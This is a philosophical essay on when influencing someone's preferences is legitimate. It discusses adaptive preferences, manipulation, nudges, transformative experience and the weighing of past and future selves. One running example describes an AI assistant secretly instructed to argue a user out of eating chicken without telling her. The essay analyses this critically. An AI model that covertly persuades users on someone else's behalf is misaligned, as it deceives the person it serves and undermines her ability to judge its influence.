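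In version C, the most important omitted fact is that someone had instructed the assistant to argue against chicken. When Maya learns this, she may distrust everything it told her and return to her old estimate of 20 percent, which puts chicken back at 8. If she then reads up elsewhere and finds that the true figure is 80 percent, she will give up chicken again. So the verdict depends on whether the judge checks her preference right away or waits until she has done her reading. Waiting is the better way to find out whether her preference is well informed, but then the covert assistant passes the test, even though Maya still has a complaint about the secrecy.

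In version B, suppose again that the feed showed her only the worst farms, when the true chance for the birds she buys is 30 percent. If the clips changed only her estimate, correcting it brings chicken back to 7, so she eats it again and the change fails the test. But suppose the clips also put her off the taste, so that she values it at 5 instead of 10. With the corrected estimate, chicken scores 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × (−5) = 2, and she keeps eating lentils. The change now passes, even though the clips misled her, because correcting her estimate doesn't remove the disgust that keeps her off chicken.

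## Examining how the change came about

Even if Maya's new preference passes the full-information test, she can object to how she came to have it. On the process view, a change in preference is legitimate if it came about in an acceptable way, whatever preference it produced.

This view explains why the clinic's patients complained about being secretly conditioned to hate cigarettes. It also means the judge doesn't have to decide whether people ought to eat chicken. She does have to say which processes are acceptable, and philosophers have argued about that for decades, often using Aesop's fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

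### Sour grapes

In *Sour Grapes*, the social theorist Elster (1983) used Aesop's fable of the fox and the grapes against utilitarianism, which judges policies by how well they satisfy people's wants. *Sour grapes* (2016), the chapter of that name in a later edition, points out that a utilitarian would see no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, since he thinks they are sour. But the fox thinks so only because he is sure he can't have them, so his preference is a poor justification for keeping them from him. Elster coined the term "adaptive preference" for cases like this.

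In his preface to Elster's book, Richard Holton adds that if people came to want whatever they had, every policy would satisfy them, and a government couldn't use utilitarianism to choose between policies. The fox would also have been better off with the grapes.

It is easy to mistake a second choice for an adaptive preference. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, imagines a teenager who would most like to be a composer, then a philosopher, then a lawyer. She learns that she isn't talented enough to compose and chooses philosophy. If she still ranks composing first, her preferences haven't changed, and she has only taken the best option left. Her preference is adaptive if she now ranks philosophy above composing and would choose it even if she could write great music. Anyone judging such a case therefore has to ask which alternatives the person prefers her choice to,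 and whether she would still prefer it if the lost option became available again.

### Adapting, planning and learning

Elster accepts some adjustments to circumstances. A Stoic or a Buddhist may deliberately train himself to want only what he can have, which Elster calls character planning and considers compatible with autonomy. But the fox and the Stoic both end up wanting less because they can't have more, so Elster needs to explain how they differ.

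In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) finds three explanations in Elster's book and rejects each as it stands. One is that adaptation is a purely causal process, but character planning presumably has causes too. Another is that adaptation happens unconsciously, but so do many ordinary desires, since hardly anyone deliberately makes himself hungry before dinner.

Elster also suggests that higher-order preferences guide the planner, while mere "drives" push the fox. Colburn objects, using the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she wishes she had no such disobedient desires. If that wish changes what she wants, a higher-order preference has shaped a lower one, so this would count as character planning. But she may wish to be obedient only because her society offers little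 to a woman who isn't.

Elster also distinguishes adaptation from learning, mainly by whether the change reverses when the options do. Suppose a man can't get opera tickets and decides that opera is dull. If he becomes keen when a friend offers him a spare seat, he had adapted. Someone who has sat through ten operas and found them dull won't change his mind because of a free ticket. Adaptation also tends to overshoot, as when the fox scorns the grapes although he only needed to stop wanting them. These signs are useful but not conclusive, because a person who has gone without something for thirty years may not want it when it becomes available, even if she never learned anything against it.

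### Hidden causes

Colburn's own explanation starts from autonomy, which he defines as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. Covert influence undermines autonomy. He calls an influence covert if it explains a person's preference only as long as she doesn't know about it.

He borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single-frame pictures of ice cream during a film and the audience comes out wanting some. If the cinema told them about the pictures, some might find other reasons for wanting ice cream and others might disown the craving. Either way, the pictures would no longer explain a preference they sincerely held. Similarly, the fox can't go on believing the grapes are sour if he knows he believes it only because they are out of reach. The Stoic, however, can know exactly why he stopped wanting luxuries and still not want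 them.

Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that Colburn hasn't shown that anything is wrong with such preferences. He suspects that Colburn confuses what causes a preference with what justifies it. For example, a woman may have become a nurse because she unconsciously wanted to please her father, and nursing may still be worth doing. In earlier work, Bruckner proposed that an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it on reflection. He has since said that this reflection should cover how the preference formed as well as what it is a preference for.

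Other defenders think that adapting is often wise. In *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, Breakey distinguishes the fox's mistake from giving up a desire that makes one unhappy, as when someone gets over a former lover. The fox wrongly concludes that the grapes would be bad for anybody. A person who stops wanting what she can't have avoids disappointment, and other people have less power over her because her happiness no longer depends on what they give her. The change can be partly deliberate, as when she burns old photographs or tells herself to grow up, so Elster's division between the fox and the Stoic leaves out most people.

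Bruckner and Breakey have a good case that people may act on adaptive preferences, but whoever caused the preference may still have done something wrong. Breakey imagines Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to get rich from it. As an adult she loves the game, and anyone who stopped her from playing would harm her, but she can still resent what her parents did. In the same way, a man may have good reason to enjoy his ice cream and still object to the cinema's methods.

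### Three ways of coming to love jazz

The AI safety researcher Nora Ammann has proposed judging whether a change in someone's values is legitimate by how far that person determined the process and whether they could slow, stop or redirect it. She illustrates this criterion with three people who come to love jazz.

Daniel finds jazz so boring that he falls asleep during a concert, but he suspects he is missing something. He spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts, and gradually comes to love it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological techniques to make its members love it. Finley has no view of jazz until a recommender system starts showing them videos about it, and a few weeks later they are obsessed with it.

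Daniel's change is legitimate on this criterion because he chose it and could have stopped at any point. Elsa may have chosen her first meetings with the cult, but its methods then took away much of her ability to turn back. Ammann considers Finley's case mixed. Finley didn't set out to appreciate jazz, and the platform may have made it harder for them to reflect and change course, but nobody did to them what the cult did to Elsa.

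One reader objected that people sometimes have good reason to give up the ability to stop, as when they cross a hanging bridge where stopping halfway would be dangerous. Ammann thinks this is a good point, but she doubts that anyone can know which commitments a better-informed self would accept, or even that there is only one such self. She also accepts that her criterion rules out some good changes, such as pressing a button that makes everyone peaceful.

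The bridge seems less of a problem if the person can decide before stepping onto it. An alcoholic might ask a residential clinic to keep his car keys for a month, knowing that he will want them back after three days. He can't get them back on day four, but he chose the arrangement while he still could, and it ends after a month. Elsa had no such choice about the drugs and the techniques if nobody told her about them beforehand.

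Being able to stop is also little help to someone who doesn't know anything is happening. In version C, Maya could have closed the app whenever she liked, but she didn't know she had a reason to.

### Acting on a half-seen value

Daniel couldn't say what was good about jazz when he started, so it is puzzling how he could have chosen to love it for a reason. In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), the philosopher Agnes Callard argues that people can act on a partial grasp of a value while knowing they don't yet appreciate it properly. She calls their reasons "proleptic", meaning anticipatory, and the whole pursuit "aspiration".

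Callard contrasts two changes in her own life. She gave up vegetarianism while visiting relatives in Hungary, because refusing their food conflicted with her wish to be a good guest. She already knew how much hospitality mattered to her, and eating meat helped her act on that value. When she began a doctorate in classics, she could have given only a vague reason, such as wanting a fulfilling life. She translated thousands of pages of Greek and Latin to find out what was good about doing so.

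Some philosophers think nobody can rationally choose to become someone with different preferences. Edna Ullmann-Margalit argues that someone deciding whether to have a child must favour either the preferences she has now or those she would have as a parent, and that favouring either is arbitrary. Agnes Callard replies that becoming a parent is a long process rather than a single choice between two selves. A person can act on a little understanding of parenthood, gain more, and act on that.

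*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a review of Callard's book *Aspiration*, agrees that she has noticed something real but finds her theory baffling, because her aspirants seem to respect their pursuits without desiring them. It might be simpler to say that they partly grasp an ordinary reason. A judge needn't settle this, because on either account Daniel had some sense of what he was after and was looking for it himself.

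This helps with the rule against changes that nobody asked for. Daniel couldn't have asked for the exact love of jazz he ended up with, but he could ask his friend, a jazz lover, to help him hear what she heard. That seems to be enough to satisfy the rule.

A cult can also tell its recruits that they will see the point once they are inside. The difference is partly in how the helper treats doubts. Callard's best teacher would listen to a student's answer and then ask for another sentence, so the student had to work out her own view. An aspirant must also be able to decide that the pursuit offers less than she had hoped, or that she would prefer another one, as Callard did when she left classics for philosophy.

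### What counts as manipulation

"Manipulation" is a natural word for what happened to Elsa, but definitions of it differ, which makes it hard for a judge to settle on one and forbid whatever it covers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts many of them by whether they focus on bypassing people's reasoning, tricking them or pressuring them.

- Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which a person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of.
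- Robert Noggle's 1996 definition is about trickery. A manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for them, for example by giving her a false belief, an unwarranted feeling of guilt or an excessive interest in something that hardly matters.
- Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King include pressure that falls short of coercion. In their example, a doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the patient gives in.

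| Case | Hidden influence | Trickery | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A teenager openly nags his parents for a phone | No | No | Yes |
| A fake review makes a traveller switch hotels | Yes | Yes | No |
| An assistant secretly argues against chicken, using only true and representative facts | Yes | Unclear | No |

The teenager's nagging isn't hidden, since his parents know what he is doing and what he wants, and it needn't involve any false belief. Most people would still call it manipulative. The assistant is a harder case for Noggle's definition. Maya's beliefs about farms became more accurate, but she wrongly assumed that the assistant had no agenda. Whether the assistant manipulated her under this definition depends on whether that mistake counts.

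Noggle has since tried to cover both trickery and pressure by defining manipulation as getting someone to make a mistake. The parents who give in may be choosing against their better judgment, which is a mistake even if they believe nothing false. Michael Klenk focuses instead on the manipulator's attitude. On his account, manipulators don't care whether their method of influence shows people reasons to think or act as intended. This seems to fit companies that adopt whatever design keeps people watching.

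Shlomo Cohen doubts that any definition of manipulation will work. He thinks influences are more or less manipulative depending on how many of several features they have, such as exploiting a weakness or lacking transparency. Anne Barnhill suggests that, for many practical purposes, defining manipulation matters less than identifying the feature someone is complaining about and asking whether it is a problem. A legislator who wants to ban manipulation needs at least a rough definition, but a judge deciding one case can follow Barnhill's advice.

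### Questions for a judge

The judge can begin by asking whether anyone disclosed the influence. It wouldn't have been enough to tell Maya that she was talking to an AI system. She needed to know that someone was trying to change what she ate. To check whether a missing disclosure mattered, the judge can ask whether the influence would have worked with it. In Crisp's example, an advertisement links a brand of cosmetics to the buyer's unconscious desire for adventure. Buyers would laugh if it simply told people with a sense of adventure to wear the brand. People can agree to some secrecy, though. Colburn mentions someone who has failed to reshape his own desires and asks an expert to do it by covert methods, knowing what the methods are for but not how they work.

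She can then ask whether the influence worked through reasons. Influence of this kind can involve emotion. Graphic pictures of what smoking does may tell smokers nothing new, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they aren't obviously manipulative, presumably because the fear they cause fits the danger. One test is whether the same method would have worked just as well for a bad cause. The clinic could have conditioned its patients to hate carrots, but a doctor couldn't have used an honest case against smoking to argue against carrots.

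Whether the person could leave depends on what she would have lost by leaving. Someone using an app she can quit in a second can leave more easily than someone who would lose all her friends by quitting a cult. Habit can also make leaving harder, as it did for the people who would pay for a tool to limit their own screen time.

Anyone judging the change should also find out whether the person could hear the other side. Someone trying to change a person's mind doesn't always have to present both sides. A campaigner at a street stall may argue for only one, since everyone can see that he is a campaigner and can talk to his opponents. Arguing for one side is much worse when it comes from a source the person believes is neutral, or from one that supplies nearly everything she reads.

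The last question is whose interest the influence served. As the piano teacher's case shows, an influencer may gain from a legitimate change. Influence can also be well-meant but manipulative. The encyclopedia describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend who manipulates her into staying away. The friend may well be justified, but it would still have been better to help her some other way. So the answer mostly helps the judge decide how carefully to check the other four questions.

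Some of the favourable answers depend on others, so a judge shouldn't just count them. A person who doesn't know about an influence has no reason to leave or to look for the opposing case, so failing to disclose it can make her other protections useless.

### Questioning the three versions

| Question | Version A: the article she asked for | Version B: the video feed | Version C: the covert assistant |
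|---|---|---|---|
| Was the influence disclosed? | Yes | Partly | No |
| Did it work through reasons? | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Could she leave? | Yes | Yes, with some effort | Only if she had known |
| Was the other side available? | Yes | Not in the feed | Elsewhere, but she had no reason to look |
| Whose interest did it serve? | Hers | The company's | That of whoever instructed the assistant |

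Version A does well on every question if the article was fair. Maya knew what she was reading and why, and she could have put it down or looked for a reply from the farmers.

Version C may not involve covert influence in Colburn's narrow sense. Suppose Maya finds out about the instruction, checks the facts and still refuses chicken. What the assistant told her about the birds explains her preference, and she knew about that all along. But she also lowered her guard because she thought nobody was trying to persuade her, and this part of the influence depended on her not knowing about the instruction. This gives her grounds for complaint, even if her new preference is sound.

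The assistant could easily have avoided the problem. If it had begun by telling her that a campaign group wanted it to argue against chicken, and had asked whether she would like to hear the case, she could have said yes, heard the same facts and ended up with the same preference. She would then have had nothing to complain about. Tests based only on the facts or the resulting preference cannot explain why this disclosure and her consent would make such a difference.

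Maya's position in version B is close to Finley's. She knew that an algorithm was choosing her clips, but probably not that it had learned that distressing ones kept her watching. The company might argue that a feed has to play something, but it chose how to select the clips. The encyclopedia answers a similar defence of nudges with the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers can't help bumping into one another. A man who uses the crush to push a job rival out of the door can't excuse himself by saying that some bumping was inevitable. The company is less to blame than he is, because it didn't want to change Maya's diet.

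How serious her complaint is depends on details the case leaves open. She had some control if she could see why a clip had appeared and ask for fewer like it, but very little if the feed kept showing her the worst farms after she had tried to skip them.

### Children, and fair processes that end badly

Children are an obvious problem for these questions. A seven-year-old didn't ask to go to school, can't leave, and doesn't understand why her teachers want her to like reading. Ammann wants to test her criterion against parenting and education.

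The best reply is that adults must answer some of the questions for a child, who should be able to take over later. Callard thinks it is appropriate for parents and teachers to decide what a young child should come to value, but disrespectful to treat a college student that way. So someone judging an upbringing can ask whether it left the child able to question what she was taught. Parents who read to their daughter every night have shaped her tastes without her consent, but she can give up novels at fifteen. Parents who teach their daughter that doubting them is wicked have made it harder for her to change her mind about anything. Adults can answer the questions for themselves, so this reply doesn't justify influencing them without asking.

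Another objection is that a fair process can end in a harmful preference. A man might read widely about climbing without ropes, talk to climbers and to the families of climbers who died, and come to want nothing else. Everyone was honest with him, and he could have stopped at any time. On the process view the change is legitimate, which may seem too generous because climbing this way could kill him.

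A legitimate change can still be a bad one, as with the taste for motorcycling. The man's sister can accept that he has no complaint against anyone and still try to argue him out of climbing. If a climber had hidden how many of his own friends had died, the man would have a complaint, because the process would have been unfair.

Examining how a preference changed doesn't address other people's complaints about the change. If someone openly and patiently argues a friend into despising immigrants, the friend may have no grounds to object to the method, but immigrants can still object to the result. A company deciding what its system may say to people has to consider those complaints too, and it can't learn how to do so by asking about the process.

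### Preferences formed under deprivation

A harder case for the process view is a preference shaped by a whole society. Enoch describes a woman in a conservative community who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. She prefers this, and she is glad that she does. Some of the process questions would reveal a problem, since she may have had nowhere else to go and may never have heard anyone disagree. But perhaps no particular person tricked her or hid anything from her.

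The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum defend the capability approach, which judges how well people's lives are going by what they are actually able to do and be. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Sen argues that someone who is hungry, ill and homeless may still be satisfied if she has learned "to take pleasure in small mercies". Her satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to whether she needs help. Nussbaum holds that people's preferences are deformed when injustice, ignorance or unreflective habit keeps them from wanting the capabilities on her list.

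Enoch agrees that something is wrong with the hungry woman's preference but doesn't think its content explains the problem. A woman in a society with no such custom might go hungry for her husband out of love, and that choice could be fully her own. He proposes that a preference is not autonomous if injustice to the person helped form it in the relevant way. The fox's change of heart would not be autonomous, for example, if somebody had stolen grapes that were rightfully his. Enoch is still judging the process, but anyone who applies his proposal has to decide what counts as injustice, so the process view loses some of its neutrality.

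It is uncertain how common such preferences are. LibreTexts cites Tania Burchardt, who analysed a British study of people born in 1970 and found that past deprivation strongly influenced whether sixteen-year-olds stayed in full-time education when they could. It also cites David Clark, who concluded that evidence from development studies gives the idea only limited support. Breakey thinks that some of the standard examples don't involve changed preferences. One is Nussbaum's account of Vasanti, a woman in an abusive marriage who seems to have thought that abuse was painful but part of a woman's lot. Breakey points out that Vasanti still hated the abuse but had given up hope of anything better.

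Discounting what people say they want can be criticised as paternalistic. Terlazzo (2016), in *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully*, notes the common complaint that calling someone's preferences adaptive is disrespectful. Outsiders can also easily be wrong. According to LibreTexts, Serene Khader warns that they may mistake a lack of options for a state of mind, overlook a sensible trade-off, or fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture.

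Khader argues that someone who suspects a group has adaptive preferences should first find out with its members how those preferences affect their lives, and then look for a way forward with them. This is slow, but it avoids deciding for people what they would want if they were free. Enoch adds that a woman's choice may be the best one open to her, and that taking it away without changing anything else would make her worse off.

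Breakey and others also distinguish between respecting a preference and building policy on it. Suppose a woman has few chances of paid work and has come to prefer staying at home. Nobody should force her to take a job, and she may be right about what will make her happy. But her preference is no reason to offer her daughters as few chances as she had.

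## Asking the person, before and after

In each of the tests so far, a judge decides which facts were missing or whether a process was fair. Khader's advice to begin with the people concerned suggests letting them decide instead. The person whose preferences changed has to live with the result, and she usually knows more than an outsider about what matters to her. But she may answer differently before and after the change.

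### Better off, as judged by themselves

The best-known test of this kind comes from writing on nudges, such as reminders and default settings, which steer people's choices without taking options away. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein hold that a nudge should make people "better off, as judged by themselves". The economist Sugden, a critic of nudging, notes that the nudge designer's opinion doesn't count under this criterion. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, compares a good nudge to a GPS device, which guides a driver to a place she has chosen. He accepts that this is mildly paternalistic, because the device is presumed to have better information about the route than she does.

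The criterion is easiest to apply when people already have a clear preference and the nudge helps them act on it. In one of Sunstein's examples, Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medicine but sometimes forgets. His doctor sends him text messages, which get him to take it, and he is glad to receive them. He would also have approved of the messages before the first one arrived.

Asking before and after also works when people know they have trouble controlling themselves. Ted smokes and wishes he had never started. Graphic pictures on cigarette packets upset him so much that he quits, and he welcomes the pictures both before and after. Sugden accepts cases like this but suspects that few people would admit to such a problem. When Sunstein asked about 200 people online, 70 percent said they had some issue with self-control. That doesn't show that they would welcome any particular nudge,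 since someone who knows he eats too much may still not want pictures of clogged arteries on his food.

The criterion doesn't work well when the nudge itself creates the approval. Suppose Mary's default health plan is a cheap one with limited cover, and she likes it and doesn't want to switch. If the default had been an expensive plan with generous cover, she would have liked that just as much. Thomas can't decide whether to have an operation. He agrees to it after his doctor stresses how much he could lose by refusing, but he would have refused just as readily if the doctor had stressed how much he could lose by going ahead. Each of these influences meets the criterion, so it can't help anyone choose between them.

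Unlike Mary and Thomas, Jonathan had a firm preference to begin with. He liked talking on the phone while driving until some vivid warnings put him off, and now he can't imagine why anyone does it. The warnings pass the test only if he is asked afterwards. Most people would side with the later Jonathan, but probably because they think he is right about the danger, not because his answer came later.

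Sunstein admits that approval produced in this way "may not be entirely comforting", and recalls the end of George Orwell's *1984*, where the defeated hero loves Big Brother. He still finds the criterion useful because it rules out some nudges. In another example, an employer moves the salads to the front of the cafeteria, and Gretchen, who used to enjoy high-calorie meals, starts eating salad and likes it. If she had disliked it, the new layout would not have met the criterion. Sunstein would choose between Mary's two plans by looking directly at people's welfare, or at what informed people pick when they have to make an active choice. If most of them picked the generous plan, that would be a reason to make it the default, though Mary might be an exception.

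### Choices that change the chooser

Mary can at least compare the costs and benefits of two health plans. The philosopher L. A. Paul describes choices where even this may be impossible because they involve a transformative experience, which both teaches someone something new and changes what she cares about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, tasting Vegemite for the first time probably only teaches the taster something. Paul's main example is having a first child, which does both. Villiger (2024) explains that a prospective parent can't foresee how much she would value parenthood, so she can't work out whether it is the better option.

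Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue in *As Judged by Themselves* that the criterion gives no unique answer for such experiences, because people might be happy whichever way they choose. If a government encourages its citizens to have children, those who do may well be grateful. If it had encouraged them to stay childless, those who stayed childless might have been grateful too.

In a more sinister example from Pettigrew, a man is firmly against adopting a child, and his government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail on him until he agrees. Within months he loves the child more than anything. The government then reveals its methods, and he says he is glad it used them, because otherwise he would never have become this child's father. The disclosure comes after the influence has given him an overwhelming reason to approve, so it doesn't protect him as disclosure often does.

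Paul and Sunstein suggest that when people's own judgments don't settle the question, welfarist criteria, meaning standards of how well people's lives go, might. For example, a government could compare the health and happiness of parents with those of similar people who stayed childless. But Paul and Sunstein acknowledge serious questions about incommensurability, the possibility that two goods have no common measure. If parents had more meaning in their lives but less sleep, there might be no correct way to weigh one against the other.

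It is also hard to apply other people's experience to oneself. The encyclopedia describes an example from the philosopher Sarah Moss in which half of all people who give birth call it miraculous, but only 10 percent of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who hasn't decided about the epidural can't simply assume she has a 50 percent chance of finding birth miraculous. Prospective parents may also differ in many ways that nobody has thought to record. Paul adds that someone who relies on such figures isn't choosing authentically, because the values come from other people.

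Some philosophers think Paul underestimates how much people can know. Elizabeth Harman argues that helping to bring up a much younger sibling gives someone at least some evidence of what being a parent is like. Paul replies that if it tells her enough, then helping to bring up the sibling was the transformative experience, and having her own child won't be. That seems fair, and it means that anyone judging the change in her preferences should ask how much she in particular could have known. But she could foresee every sleepless night and still not know whether to go by what she cares about now or what she would care about later.

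### Preferences about preferences

She could ask herself which of the two sets of preferences she would rather have. Ashton and Franklin think only higher-order preferences like this can separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, to avoid missing out on a whole kind of cooking. If a recipe app slowly taught this person to like mushrooms, the change would be welcome. The same app might have the same effect on someone who was happy disliking them. Anyone who measured only the size of the change, or traced only its causes, would find no difference between the two cases.

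Ashton and Franklin point out that someone can disapprove of a preference without wanting to lose it. He may enjoy a film, wish he didn't, and still not want his taste to be any different next year. People also have preferences about how their preferences change. They generally like changes they bring about themselves, by learning or trying things, and may resent the same change if someone else produces it without permission. For example, a person could want to like mushrooms but object to being secretly conditioned to like them.

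To respect these wishes, a system could ask users before showing them something likely to change their preferences, much as film ratings warn people about what a film contains. It could also tell them what it has inferred about them, such as a liking for 1970s musicals, and let them correct any mistakes. This would be most useful when the system has wrongly treated a new taste as a lasting one.

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects to letting higher-order preferences decide, partly because they may change along with the preferences they judge. A woman who doesn't want children may be glad that she doesn't. If she becomes a parent, she may want to spend most of her time with her child and be just as glad that she wants this. Appealing to a still higher level of preference may not help. Pettigrew imagines preferring a television talent show to Handel, wishing to prefer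 Handel, and hating the snobbery in that wish. Any of these attitudes could change too.

Ashton and Franklin think higher-order preferences are at least more stable. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy. But they accept that a chronic illness can change both. They also admit that a recommender might target a user's higher-order preferences and, once it had changed them, could change her other preferences with her apparent approval.

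Pettigrew's other objection is that higher-order preferences have no obvious authority. Someone who believes that the temperature is below 15 degrees but denies that it is below 30 has to give up either the belief or the denial. Similarly, the man who prefers talent shows but wishes he preferred Handel could either learn to love Handel or stop being ashamed of his taste. Friedman's example of the wife who wishes she had no disobedient desires is a good reason not to assume that the higher-order preference should always take priority.

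A judge can answer this objection by treating what a person says about how others may influence her as permission or refusal. This doesn't require claiming that higher-order preferences are wiser or more truly her own. When a patient refuses an operation, his refusal counts because it is his body, even if the surgeon knows better. On this view, what a person says beforehand has particular weight, because permission has to come before the act. The view is less helpful to someone deciding for herself whether to become a parent, because she isn't asking anyone's permission.

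### Averaging over a person's selves

Pettigrew's own solution is to treat a person as a series of selves. He thinks she should make decisions using an average of the utilities that her past, present and future selves assign to each outcome, perhaps giving some selves more weight than others. For beliefs, he thinks she should rely only on her current ones, since they should already take account of what she has learned.

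Suppose Ruth is deciding whether to adopt a child. Adopting is worth 3 to her present self and 9 to the parent she would become. Staying childless is worth 8 to her now and would still be worth 8 to her future childless self. If w is the future self's share of the weight and the present self has the rest, adopting scores

3(1 − w) + 9w = 3 + 6w

Staying childless scores 8 whatever the weights are. Adoption therefore wins only if 3 + 6w is greater than 8, meaning the future self has more than five sixths of the weight.

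| | Worth to present self | Worth to future self | Equal weights | 90 percent on future self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt | 3 | 9 | 6 | 8.4 |
| Stay childless | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The future parent would be happier with her life than the future childless woman would be with hers, by 9 to 8, so someone who considered only later approval would recommend adoption. The average also reflects how much the present Ruth would be giving up.

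The threshold can be much lower. In Pettigrew's example, Aneri is choosing between joining the police and becoming a conservation officer. Police work is worth 3 to her now, but she expects the job to make her value conformity more, and it would then be worth 10. Conservation is worth 5 to her both now and later. If her future self's values get weight w and her present values get the rest, police work scores 3 + 7w, which beats conservation when w is more than two sevenths.

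Past selves can also affect the result. Suppose that ten years ago Ruth longed for a child and would have given adoption 9 and childlessness 3. If she gives that past self 20 percent of the weight, her present self 30 percent and her future self 50 percent, adoption scores 0.2 × 9 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.5 × 9 = 7.2. Childlessness scores 0.2 × 3 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.5 × 8 = 7.0, so adoption comes out slightly ahead even though her future self has only half the weight.

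Brandt thought it would be strange for anyone to decide partly on the basis of what she wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew disagrees, at least when past selves made sacrifices that benefit the present self. His character Blandine wanted to be a musician and gave up time with her school friends to practise. She gave up more of it to study, because she didn't expect to earn much from music and wanted other skills she could make money from. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music, and now she wants to study physics. She owes her university place partly to that earlier effort. Pettigrew thinks she may reasonably give her old ambition some weight, as a granddaughter might consider the wishes of a dead grandmother who had worked to educate her. If he is right, an influencer can't assume that a preference stops counting as soon as someone gets rid of it.

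### Who sets the weights, and on what scale

Pettigrew thinks rationality hardly restricts how people weight their different selves. He doesn't require equal weights, because they could leave someone alienated from her own decisions. He suggests giving more weight to selves more closely connected to the present self, for example through shared memories or values. On this approach, the more an influence changes someone's values, the less weight her later self should get. That would protect people from an influencer who hoped to win them over completely. But it would also count against becoming a parent, and Ruth would find it hard to justify giving more than five sixths of the weight to a self so unlike her.

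An influencer shouldn't set the weights, because he could approve almost any change by giving nearly all the weight to the future self. Even with fixed weights, he could try to make the new preference stronger. If he could make Ruth so attached to her child that adoption was worth 60 to her future self, adoption would win with only 9 percent of the weight on that self, since 0.91 × 3 + 0.09 × 60 is about 8.1. It seems best for Ruth to set the weights herself before anyone tries to influence her. She might refuse to give her future self any weight, but an influencer who overruled her would need a better reason than expecting her to be grateful later.

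The averages also make sense only if all the selves' utilities are on one scale. Since the unit of utility is arbitrary, the parent's 9 could equally be 4.5, and adoption could then never have the higher average, whatever the weights. So the five-sixths threshold means nothing until someone explains why the parent's 9 and the childless woman's 8 are on the same scale.

One proposal is to set the utility of every self's worst outcome at 0 and her best at 1. Pettigrew objects that a person could then raise the utility of a lemon ice cream just by imagining worse and worse tortures, because each new worst outcome would become the 0 and push everything else up. Another proposal, from the economist John Harsanyi, is for Ruth to imagine herself in both positions and ask whether it would be better to be her present self losing her job or her future self watching her child lose one. But if parenthood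 is transformative, she may not be able to imagine the second position well enough to answer.

Pettigrew thinks a related method can work, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as an open question. It also describes Paul's objection that, even with a common scale, it is inappropriate for people to treat their future selves as third parties whose interests they weigh against their own. The average is probably most useful to a judge as a reminder that neither the earlier nor the later answer should automatically count for everything, and she shouldn't expect it to settle a dispute.

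### Opportunities to choose and to learn

Sugden thinks economists should stop looking for a person's true preferences. He objects to picturing a person as a rational agent with stable preferences inside an error-prone shell, and he doubts that psychology supports this picture. He would instead protect people's opportunities. On this view, it is good for Ruth to be able to get whatever she turns out to want, even if she wants something different next year, and nobody has to decide which of her selves is right.

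This avoids the problem of comparing utilities, but people don't always want more opportunity. The participants in the social media experiment would have paid for a tool that limited their screen time. The economist Christian Schubert objects that Sugden's approach leaves too little room for people who want to constrain themselves. Schubert thinks people need the opportunity to learn new preferences as well as to act on those they have.

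The difference matters for the man whose reading app recommends only crime novels. He has plenty of chances to act on his current preferences, but much less chance to learn that he would love poetry. An app that sometimes suggested a poem, and let him turn the suggestions off, would give him that chance without deciding for him what he ought to like.

For Ruth, protecting opportunities might mean letting her talk to people who adopted and people who decided against it, look after a friend's child for a week, and withdraw at any point before the adoption becomes final. These opportunities would help her without anyone having to predict which life she would prefer. After the adoption, she can no longer simply change her mind, because the child needs her. When a choice is irreversible, the most important opportunities therefore come before it.

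Giving people opportunities can't replace getting their permission. An influencer could leave every option open and still lie about the options, as the writer of the fake hotel review did. Schubert's version is better at detecting this, since false information interferes with learning. But someone who learned only true things could still object to how a persuader chose and presented them.

### Asking twice

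A judge can combine these ideas by asking the person beforehand which kinds of change she would welcome, then asking her again afterwards. An AI system that maximised only her earlier approval or only her later approval would lack this check.

The question asked beforehand should be about kinds of change and methods of influence, because people seldom know exactly what they will come to want. Daniel didn't when he aspired to love jazz. But people can often say whether they mind if what they read changes their diet, whether a music app may introduce them to unfamiliar styles, and whether anyone may try to persuade them without telling them. Where possible, someone other than the influencer should ask. The wording should also vary, since the question itself can affect the answer.

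The answer also depends on when the person is asked. Pettigrew describes someone who at one o'clock would like to spend five minutes on social media. Five minutes later, with the app open, he wants to stay for half an hour. Once he has logged off, he again thinks five minutes would have been best. A company that asked him while he was scrolling would conclude that he approved. It should ask him when he isn't using the app, and perhaps again a few weeks later. It should also explain how the influence worked, so that he can judge the method as well as the result.

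| Before | After | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| She welcomes this kind of change | She approves | Accept it, if the influencer used a method she had agreed to |
| She welcomes this kind of change | She regrets it | Stop, and help her reverse it if she wants to |
| She objects | She approves | Let her keep the new preference, but don't treat her approval as permission |
| She objects | She regrets it | Stop, and repair the effects as far as possible |
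| She has no view, or nobody asked | She approves | Find out how the change came about, and whether she would have approved of the opposite result too |

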